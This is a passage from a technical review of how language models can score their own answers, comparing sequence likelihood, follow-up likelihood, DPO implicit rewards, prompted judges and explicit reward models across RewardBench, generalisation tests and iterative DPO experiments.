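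Developers can steer likelihood with instructions much as they steer a judge, because changing the prompt changes the probability of every answer. This answers the common objection that they can't adjust what likelihood measures, though they have less control over how an instruction affects the score than they do with a judge. In another experiment, Li and colleagues placed different instructions before the question and recomputed the reward, using a dataset with separate preferences for academic work, business, literature and art, and entertainment. With the academic instruction, accuracy was 76.9% on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment preferences. With the entertainment instruction, it was 30.4% and 72.1%. In all four domains, the matching instruction gave the highest accuracy.

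Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a weighted endogenous reward, which raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. They compared the result only with the untrained model. In their example, the original model starts writing Python code and then invents the program's output, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Some of the gain could therefore come from better presentation rather than better mathematics.

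### Scoring what the user might say next

The endogenous reward makes judge prompting look like a special case of sequence likelihood. When a developer asks the model whether an answer is correct and reads the probability of "yes", that probability is the likelihood of a one-word reply to a new prompt. Judge prompting scores a verdict that follows the answer, while sequence likelihood scores the answer itself. A developer can also score other text that follows the answer, such as the user's next message.

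Zhang, Chong and colleagues call this follow-up likelihood. If an answer is helpful, a thankful reply should be more probable than a complaint. They wrote lists of positive and negative replies and compared the average log-probability of each list after the answer:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f\in F^+}\log p(f\mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f\in F^-}\log p(f\mid x,y)$$

F⁺ is the set of positive replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and F⁻ is the set of negative ones, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." There are ten of each for three aspects of helpfulness: whether the answer makes sense, is engaging, and follows the instruction. The final score is the average over the three aspects.

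Scoring a fixed set of replies avoids the main length problem in sequence likelihood. The model scores the same 60 replies after every answer, so a longer answer adds no terms to the sum. A rare word in the answer doesn't directly lower the score, because only the replies' probabilities count. The answer can still affect the score through how the model predicts users will react, and it could predict that they prefer long or confident answers.

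On the preference pairs and ratings described above, follow-up likelihood did much better than the log-probability of the answer. Average accuracy rose from 56.3% to 66.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.7% to 63.6% for Qwen2 7B. The correlation with ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.43 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.32 for Qwen2. On SHP, where Llama's log-probabilities had favored the less preferred answer more often than not, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 57.8%.

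The method needs both lists. Llama's accuracy fell to 54.7% with only the positive replies and to 57.5% with only the negative ones. Some answers probably make both praise and complaints more likely, and subtracting one list's score from the other's removes that shared effect. Dividing by the reference model's probability has a similar effect in the implicit reward.

Follow-up likelihood was also good at comparing whole models. Zhang, Chong and colleagues scored answers from 30 chat models and compared each model's average with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. With Llama 3 8B as the scorer, the correlation was 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 of ArmoRM, an explicit reward model trained on about a million labelled pairs. Averaging over 865 answers per model removed much of the noise that makes it difficult to compare individual answers, as a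 developer must when labelling preference pairs.

The researchers then used the scores to label each model's own answers and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, but Qwen2 7B's fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the scorer on 100,000 written comments about answers, which GPT-3.5 had rephrased as users' remarks, the two models reached 34.2% and 34.3%. That fine-tuning adds outside supervision, although it needs no labeled preference pairs.

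In a separate comparison with the same training settings but different prompts, Llama 3 8B reached 32.6% with follow-up labels from the original model, 35.2% with labels from the fine-tuned scorer and 41.4% with labels from ArmoRM. Follow-up likelihood thus recovered a useful signal from a model's probabilities without any preference labels, but a large explicit reward model still produced much better training data.

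## Which signal ranks unfamiliar answers correctly

As training changes a model's answers, they can drift from a scorer's training data in wording or subject. A token-level shift changes the wording but keeps the meaning, as in a paraphrase or translation. A domain shift changes the subject, as when a scorer trained on general chat has to rank mathematics solutions. In small models, the implicit reward ranks reworded answers poorly but often does well on new subjects.

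Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with explicit reward models. These models score another model's answers, not their own, but they can learn from the same preference pairs as the implicit reward, so researchers can isolate the effect of how a model computes its score.

### RewardBench results by type of scorer

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 80 models. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two strong models of each type. The last column covers four older preference datasets, which include people's choices between summaries and between Reddit replies.

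| Scorer | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| FsfairX 8B | Explicit | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| StableLM 2 12B | Implicit | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Judge | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
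| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Judge | 93.0 | 47.1 | 83.5 | 77.4 | not given |

All six did well on ordinary chat but differed most on the older datasets. The implicit rewards in the paper's main results scored between 41% and 56% on those datasets, so many did no better than guessing. Some explicit models had an advantage because their training data came from the same collections, but Starling-RM-34B reached 71.4% without it. Plain likelihood had similar trouble with Reddit replies in Zhang, Chong and colleagues' tests.

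These models differ in age, size and training data as well as type, so the table can't show that the type of score caused the differences. Explicit models also didn't win everywhere. On the hard chat pairs that include a well-written answer to a slightly different question, the implicit reward of Qwen1.5 14B Chat reached 83.6%, compared with 67.9% for ArmoRM and 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a best-of-four test built mostly from real users' prompts that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. An explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 84.1%. As prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Gemini was better than the top model at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at spotting answers that strayed from the question (80.5% against 98.4%).

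Large judges could therefore compete with explicit reward models in 2025, but small ones were far behind. Qwen3 8B scored 32.2% when Wang and colleagues prompted it to grade answers one at a time, while an explicit reward model built on Qwen3 8B scored 78.4%. The two teams may have used different procedures, but any difference was probably too small to explain the 46-point gap.

A high score on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee good training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse models after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that their newer benchmark predicts best-of-N results well but training results less fully.

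### Two kinds of reward from the same data

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this by training both kinds of reward from the same starting models on the same preference pairs. The training datasets were UltraFeedback, conversations from Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each reward on new pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the three training datasets.

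| Model | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On familiar data, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate. On other datasets, both lost more than 10 points of accuracy, and the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, typically by a few points.

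The gap between the implicit and explicit rewards depended on how different the new data were from the training data. For Gemma 2B, the implicit reward was about a point better than the explicit one on two other chat datasets when both were trained on Chatbot Arena. When both were trained on Anthropic's data, the implicit reward was about 5 points worse on Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench, where the implicit reward scored higher after training on Chatbot Arena (60.1% against 56.3%) but 6 to 7 points lower after training on either of the other two datasets.

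Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers. To separate these effects, the researchers trained scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. They also kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Llama 3 8B, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward in both tests.

### How wording affects the implicit reward

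*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Razin, Lin, Yao and Arora, attributes the gap to how each kind of reward model learns. A language model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model scores the answer with a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights, while the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the answer's specific tokens.

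Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′. They assumed that the representations stay fixed and training changes only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta g\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

Here h is the hidden representation, η is the step size, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The new answer's score rises if its representation lines up better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's, and its wording affects the score change only through that representation.

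For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answers:

$$\Delta \hat r(x',y') \approx \eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}(y_w)\,\big\langle h(x',y'_{<i}),\,h(x,y_{w,<j})\big\rangle - \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}(y_l)\,\big\langle h(x',y'_{<i}),\,h(x,y_{l,<j})\big\rangle\Big]$$

$$c_{ij}(v) = \mathbf{1}[y'_i = v_j] - \pi(y'_i\mid x,v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j\mid x',y'_{<i}) + \sum_t \pi(t\mid x',y'_{<i})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<j})$$

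The first term of c is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's place. The last term measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

Suppose that, at one position in both answers, the model would write "yes" or "sure" with a probability of 0.5 each, and that the chosen training answer has "yes". If the new answer also has "yes", c is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which raises its reward. If the new answer has "sure", c is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, which lowers its reward by the same amount. The two probabilities sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

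### A theorem about one-token answers

In a simplified case, Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit reward learns nothing at all about new words. The theorem assumes that:

- hidden representations stay fixed during training;
- every answer in the training set is one token long;
- both kinds of reward model are able to fit the training set perfectly.

Training uses gradient descent with small enough steps, and the implicit reward's reference model is the model before training.

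Under these conditions, both kinds of reward learn to rank every training pair correctly. On pairs of one-token answers that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, with ties counting as half, however good the representations are. The explicit reward can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks at least those new pairs that the following direction u\* ranks correctly:

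$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\, h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

This direction separates chosen from rejected answers by the widest margin. The guarantee is useful only if the representations group answers by meaning.

The implicit reward fails because each token has its own row of weights in the last layer, and training on a one-token pair changes only the rows for the chosen and rejected tokens. All other tokens gain or lose probability by the same factor, because the probabilities must add up to one. In this invented example, the vocabulary has four tokens, "yes" is the chosen answer, "no" is the rejected answer, and β is 0.1.

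| Token | Probability before training | After training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.015 | −0.30 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.075 | −0.10 |
| nope | 0.20 | 0.075 | −0.10 |

The model has learned to score "yes" above "no" but still scores "certainly" and "nope" equally. An explicit reward model could rank "certainly" above "nope" if its representation of "certainly" resembled that of "yes".

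Real answers have many tokens, and real training also changes the representations. The theorem therefore explains how the failure can happen but doesn't predict how often it does in practice.

### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues next tested the idea with all the weights trainable. They used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts, each asking a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

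Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit reward score the wrong paraphrase higher.

The opening words probably contributed to the reversal. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", and the only training answers that began that way expressed disagreement. A model that had learned to avoid starting with "My" would rank these paraphrases wrongly. This fits the theory, under which the implicit reward should pick up such superficial cues. However, paraphrases with different openings might have produced a figure closer to 50%.

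### New wording and new subjects

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used ordinary preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained one set of scorers on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong math solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase UltraFeedback's test answers and translate them into French and Spanish.

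They also trained a third kind of scorer to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the six models, with three training runs for each.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Trained to say yes or no | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
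| | In French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| | In Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 48.7 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| | Paraphrased | 46.7 | 53.0 | 43.3 |
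| | In French | 48.4 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| | In Spanish | 48.5 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 64.5 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward was about 11 points more accurate than the implicit one on the paraphrased answers. But its lead was about as large on the ordinary test pairs, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3.

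Razin and colleagues answer that ordinary test pairs already involve a mild token-level shift, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but it means the paraphrases add little evidence beyond the ordinary test. The mathematics results support the theory better. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward was 97.2% accurate on new pairs from the same source but only 51.5% accurate on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the explicit reward was 98.8% accurate.

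The gap on UltraFeedback's ordinary test pairs also conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found almost no gap on familiar data. The amount of training may explain this. Lin and colleagues used far more preference pairs and went through them once or twice, whereas Razin and colleagues went through 2,000 pairs five times, until the models ranked over 99% of them correctly. A model that sees a few examples many times has more chance to memorise particular words.

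The implicit reward often ranked answers on new subjects better than the explicit reward did. After training on chat, it was 22 points better on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 points better on code, and the two tied on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, it was 14 points better on code, but neither reward did better than chance on chat.

The 22-point lead in mathematics may reflect writing style more than correctness. In those pairs, a person wrote the correct reference solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, so a scorer can do well by preferring the human style. The implicit reward's accuracy on these pairs fell from 73.7% to 51.5% when the training data changed from chat to mathematics, which is hard to explain if the reward depended on whether the working was correct.

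The code results are more convincing because correct and buggy programs often differ by only one or two tokens, which may favor a score that is sensitive to individual tokens. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open. The implicit reward also doesn't always have an advantage on new subjects. Lin and colleagues found that it trailed when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles.

Other differences between the two rewards could explain the results, so Razin and colleagues tested two of them. An explicit reward model usually uses only the representation at the end of the answer, so they trained one that averages the representations of all the tokens. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference model, which makes it the model's own log-probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, neither change altered the pattern. The second result is the closest this study comes to a test of sequence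 likelihood, but the researchers had trained that likelihood on preference pairs, so it doesn't show how an ordinary chat model's likelihood would handle paraphrases.

The explicit reward also separated chosen and rejected answers by wider margins, relative to the scale of each model's scores. Small margins can slow reinforcement learning because they give the model little indication of which way to change.

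### Models trained to answer "yes" or "no"

The scorer trained to say "yes" or "no" is the nearest thing in the study to a judge. It reads the question and the answer, followed by a request to say whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of "yes". Training makes "yes" more probable after chosen answers and "no" more probable after rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(\text{yes}\mid x,y_w,\text{question}) - \log \pi(\text{no}\mid x,y_l,\text{question})$$

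This score uses the model's ordinary output layer, as the implicit reward does. But it always uses the probabilities of the same tokens, so a paraphrase changes only the representation before them. Razin and colleagues repeated their calculation for this scorer and found that its learning depends mainly on those representations. The scorer also ranked all the paraphrases correctly in the test of agreement and disagreement. Its results on chat data resembled the explicit reward's, including the failure on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

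These models had trained on the same preference pairs as the other scorers, whereas a prompted judge, such as those Garg and colleagues tested, has learned nothing from those pairs. The results therefore don't show how well a prompted judge would do. Prompted judges share only the method of reading the score, which is to ask a question about the answer. This method avoids the direct competition between synonyms that affects the implicit reward, but the judge can still prefer familiar wording for other reasons.

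### Checking an answer without being able to write one

The implicit reward may also be weaker because the model has to learn to write good answers, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Raising the implicit reward of an answer also raises the model's probability of writing it. The implicit reward should therefore do worse than an explicit one on tasks where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. Lin and colleagues mention a version of this conjecture from earlier work.

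Razin and colleagues proved that the argument doesn't hold. An implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the model remains almost incapable of writing a correct answer. The total probability of correct answers need not rise above

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank every answer correctly and still write a correct one less than once in six million attempts. The reward measures the change in probability, so an answer can have a high reward and still be very unlikely.

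The researchers used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether training produces such a solution. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They generated 1,000 networks of ten points for training and 200 for testing. Each preference pair contained one valid route and one invalid one.

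| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training networks | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes written | not applicable | 0 |

The model, Pythia 1B, learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones slightly better with the implicit reward. It had one attempt to write a route for each training and test network, and it never produced a valid one. More attempts might have produced rare successes, but the model clearly didn't need to learn to write routes in order to check them.

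The task is artificial, and every answer uses the same ten point numbers, so no answer contains an unfamiliar synonym. This may be why the implicit reward did so well. The experiment rules out one explanation for the implicit reward's poor performance elsewhere and is consistent with the one based on wording.

### Larger scorers

The controlled experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. In RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues tested implicit rewards from models of up to 72 billion parameters, including two series that kept the training method roughly the same across sizes. Tulu 2's overall score rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 73.4 at 13 billion and 76.1 at 70 billion. Its score on the older preference datasets rose from 47.7% to 52.8%. Qwen1.5's overall score hardly changed, at 68.7 for 7 billion parameters, 69.8 for 14 billion and 68.2 for 72 billion.

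The gap between implicit and explicit rewards may shrink as models get larger. Lin and colleagues found that on other datasets, the implicit reward scored an average of 3.7 points below the explicit reward for Gemma 2B and 1.4 points below for Gemma 7B. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### A model's own answers

These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than an explicit reward trained on the same data. But their test only compared answers from the model that supplied the implicit reward. This favours the implicit reward, because one model's answers to a prompt tend to share vocabulary and style, so differences in wording are less likely to distort the score.

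A common style doesn't remove the problem entirely, because two good answers from one model can still use different words, and new prompts bring new vocabulary. Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards in iterative DPO, where the model being trained writes all the answers. They started from Gemma 2B after DPO on UltraFeedback and sampled eight answers to each prompt in a new set. After two rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit reward labels and to 11.1% with implicit ones.

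The implicit reward still improved the model, but much less. This test doesn't directly check Chen and colleagues' method, because Lin and colleagues computed the implicit reward from the first DPO model throughout, while Chen and colleagues recomputed it each round and corrected it for length. Recomputing the reward might keep it closer to the model's current wording or reinforce the cues the model has already learned.

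A self-score starts with one advantage that accuracy tables don't show. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best in RLHF when it comes from the same lineage as the model it trains, and that a mismatch can greatly reduce the benefit even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. A self-score always shares that lineage, and an explicit reward model can too if developers build it from the same starting model.

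## Which signal labels better preference data, and what their disagreement shows

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs only indirectly indicates what happens when a model trains on its own labels. Three groups tested this more directly by running iterative DPO with different labelling signals. In all three tests, models trained on implicit-reward labels scored about 3 to 7 points higher in length-controlled win rate than models trained on judge labels. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and much of the largest lead comes from a length correction.

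The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Kim and colleagues used PairRM as the outside reward model, and Zhou and colleagues used a Skywork model.

| Experiment | Start | Judge | Implicit reward | Likelihood | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B, three rounds | 9.03 | 9.28 | 14.41 | not tested | 11.87 |
| The same group, one round | 10.57 | not tested | 15.08 or 13.73 | 12.83 | 13.57 |
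| Chen and colleagues, Zephyr 7B, round 1 | 12.69 | 15.36 | 19.03 | not tested | not tested |
| Round 2 | | 14.14 | 20.71 | not tested | not tested |
| The same group, Llama 3 8B, round 1 | 18.20 | 20.30 | 25.08 | not tested | not tested |
| Round 2 | | 21.80 | 27.55 | not tested | not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues, Mistral 7B, three rounds | 10.2 to 10.7 | 10.74 | 14.15 | not tested | 15.91 |

### The same seed labels for each signal

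Only Kim and colleagues tested all three self-scoring signals, in their work on a method called SPA. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on conversations and then ran DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, about 3% of that dataset. They followed this with three rounds of self-labelling, using 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts with two answers to each prompt.

The comparison was fair to the judge, which was a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on judging examples built from the same 2,000 pairs. It was given both answers, and its label came from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", so ties were not a problem. The full SPA method also softens the labels of the 10% of pairs that look least certain, which raised the final win rate from 14.41% to 15.39%. The judge's labels were not softened, so 14.41% is the right figure to compare with the judge's 9.28%.

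The remaining difference was that the judge stayed fixed while the implicit reward changed with the policy. Kim and colleagues tested whether this mattered by starting the second-round judge from the latest policy and fine-tuning it on the same judging examples. This raised the win rate after that round only from 9.49% to 9.74%, while SPA averaged 15.46% at the same point, so an outdated judge explains very little of the gap.

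The difference is much smaller on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. The model trained on judge labels scored 6.67, and the one trained on uncleaned implicit labels scored 6.86. The model trained only on the 2,000 seed pairs scored 6.81, and the one trained on PairRM's labels scored highest of the four, at 6.98. SPA also barely improved the model's coding and made it worse at mathematics.

The one-round test isolates the choice of reference model. All its runs started from the same model, which had already completed one round of self-labelling, and none used the label cleaning.

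| Labels for the next round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, original reference model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Implicit reward, previous round's model | 13.73 | 17.66 |
| PairRM | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Likelihood alone | 12.83 | 12.35 |

Likelihood alone gave the smallest improvement. Its labels hardly changed the raw win rate, which suggests that they led to shorter answers than the implicit labels did. Summing the score over tokens would encourage this. The implicit reward did better with the original reference model, perhaps because the score then still includes the effect of the 2,000 seed labels.

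The 1.35-point difference between the two reference models could be noise. When Kim and colleagues repeated SPA with different random draws of 2,000 seed pairs, the win rates after two rounds were 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%. The gap of more than 5 points between implicit and judge labels is larger than this spread, although they did not repeat the judge run with other draws.

How much the implicit labels help depends heavily on how many outside labels the model trained on first. After two rounds, SPA reached 10.36% with about 500 seed pairs, 12.36% with 1,000, 16.23% with 2,000 and 18.52% with 6,000. More seed pairs improved ordinary DPO and also increased what self-labelling added to it, from about 2.5 points with the smallest set to about 7 with the two largest.

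Kim and colleagues also tried SPA without any preference pairs. They used Mistral 7B Instruct as the policy and the base Mistral 7B as the reference, so the score measured how much more probable instruction tuning had made a response. The length-controlled win rate rose only slightly, from 10.14% to 11.59%, but this shows that the log-ratio can contain some useful information even when the policy has not been trained on preferences.

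### How much of DICE's lead comes from the length correction

Chen and colleagues tested DICE's two additions, the length penalty and the replayed original pairs, in the first round with Zephyr. The table gives length as the average number of characters per answer.

| Labels | Length penalty | Original pairs mixed in | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
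| Implicit | none | none | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| Implicit | 0.023 | none | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| Implicit | 0.046 | none | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
| Implicit | none | half | 15.92 | 19.08 | 2,600 |
| Implicit | 0.023 | half | 19.03 | 17.67 | 1,848 |
| Implicit | 0.046 | half | 14.91 | 10.80 | 1,185 |
| Judge | none | none | 15.36 | 17.81 | not given |

Without either addition, the implicit labels did 2 points worse than the judge labels and only slightly better than the untrained starting point of 12.69%. The length penalty alone added 5.6 points. Mixing in original pairs added 2.6 points without the penalty but almost nothing with it. The penalty also has to be about the right size, since doubling it cut the average answer to less than half its length and removed most of the gain.

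Chen and colleagues ran the same search for the penalty that best evened out the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the judge-labeled data. The best value was zero, so the judge baseline used no length correction. Whole-number grades may have made a small correction impossible, because when several answers tie on a grade, even a tiny penalty picks the shortest and overcorrects. The models trained on judge labels still had higher raw win rates than length-controlled win rates, so some preference for length may have remained.

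The judge baseline did not use the original pairs, so a like-for-like comparison uses DICE without them. That version's best win rate over two rounds was 18.88% for Zephyr and 26.93% for Llama 3, compared with 15.36% and 21.80% for judge labels. With the length search applied to both signals and original labels used for neither, the implicit reward leads by about 3.5 points for Zephyr and 5 points for Llama 3, which is less than the headline difference for both models.

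Tuning could have favoured DICE, because Chen and colleagues chose the share of original pairs by its results on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they then reported. They checked this on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The share that did best on one benchmark also did best or tied for best on the other. DICE also led on Arena-Hard, scoring 18.45% against 13.47% with Zephyr and 39.13% against 27.99% with Llama 3 after two rounds.

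A more serious weakness is that Chen and colleagues used Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt without the worked examples of judging that had improved the original judge most. The experiment shows that the implicit reward beats an untrained judge. It gives less evidence about how the implicit reward compares with a judge whose score comes from token probabilities, as Kim and colleagues' did.

For Llama 3, judge labels gave no improvement over reusing the original data. Continuing DPO on the original preference pairs, and updating the reference model each round, raised the win rate to 22.50%, compared with 21.80% after two rounds of judge labels. The same continued training lowered Zephyr's win rate to 4.58% by the second round, so new answers clearly mattered more for that model. The advantage of implicit labels also did not last. In a third round, Zephyr's win rate fell to 14.02% with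 DICE and 13.95% with the judge, and Llama 3's fell to 20.61% and 16.86%.

DICE's preference pairs also improved results with methods other than DPO. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr with three other preference losses, first on the original pairs and then on first-round pairs from DICE. The length-controlled win rate rose from 14.83% to 18.51% with IPO, from 13.51% to 15.92% with a hinge loss and from 13.92% to 14.88% with KTO. Both the answers and the labels in the new pairs came from different sources than in the original pairs, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on the model's own answers is one of the main sources of their gains.

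Kim and colleagues got the opposite result from a length penalty. In their second round, the penalty cut average length from 2,749 to 2,448 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. The two setups sample answers differently, which could explain this. DICE picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, so a preference for length has many chances to affect the choice. Kim and colleagues sampled only two answers and capped each at 300 tokens, which left less bias to correct. A developer would need to measure the length gap in the labelled pairs before deciding whether to add a penalty.

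### A third comparison and its noise

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a newer version of Mistral 7B, with 4,000 prompts and four answers per prompt in each round. Implicit labels raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.66% to 14.15%. Judge labels raised it from 10.65% to 12.58% in the first round, but it fell to 11.37% in the second and 10.74% in the third.

The starting models give a rough idea of the noise. Zhou and colleagues prepared one for each of four methods, and the models' win rates ranged from 10.18% to 10.81%. Some had seen different judging examples, but the models for the implicit reward and the outside reward model were trained the same way and still differed by about half a point. Three rounds of sampling and training add randomness that this spread doesn't include. The 1.8-point lead of the outside reward model's labels over the implicit reward's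 labels is therefore uncertain, and the 3.4-point lead of the implicit reward's labels over the judge's labels is only somewhat more certain.

Judge labels gave about 3,600 pairs per round instead of 4,000 because of ties. The implicit reward started at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues compute it against the base Mistral 7B, and the first policy had no preference training, so the first round's scores reflected only supervised fine-tuning. The win rate dipped to 10.43% in that round and rose in the next two.

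Judge labels looked more successful with Mistral 7B Instruct by raw win rate, which rose from 16.14% to 28.44% over three rounds, but most of that gain came from longer answers. The average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round and then fell to 24.01%. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a smaller case. With judge labels, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 2.99% to 3.93% and then fell to 2.74%.

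Experiments have produced mixed results on whether outside reward models label preference data better than implicit rewards do. Kim and colleagues found that PairRM's labels did worse than implicit ones, but Zhou and colleagues found that Skywork's did better. Explicit reward labels also did better in Lin and colleagues' test, so they recommended an explicit reward model for iterative DPO. The quality of the particular outside model probably matters more here than the general type.

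### Why two scores can disagree on half of all pairs

Zhou and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward and the judge gave opposite labels in each round of their judge-labelled run. On newly generated pairs, the disagreement rate was 49.5% in the first round, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third. On pairs the model had already trained on, it fell from 50.0% to 48.3%. If the two sets of labels were independent and random, the expected rate would be 50%.

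This doesn't mean that both signals were guessing. Suppose the judge is correct on a share a of pairs and the implicit reward on a share b, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

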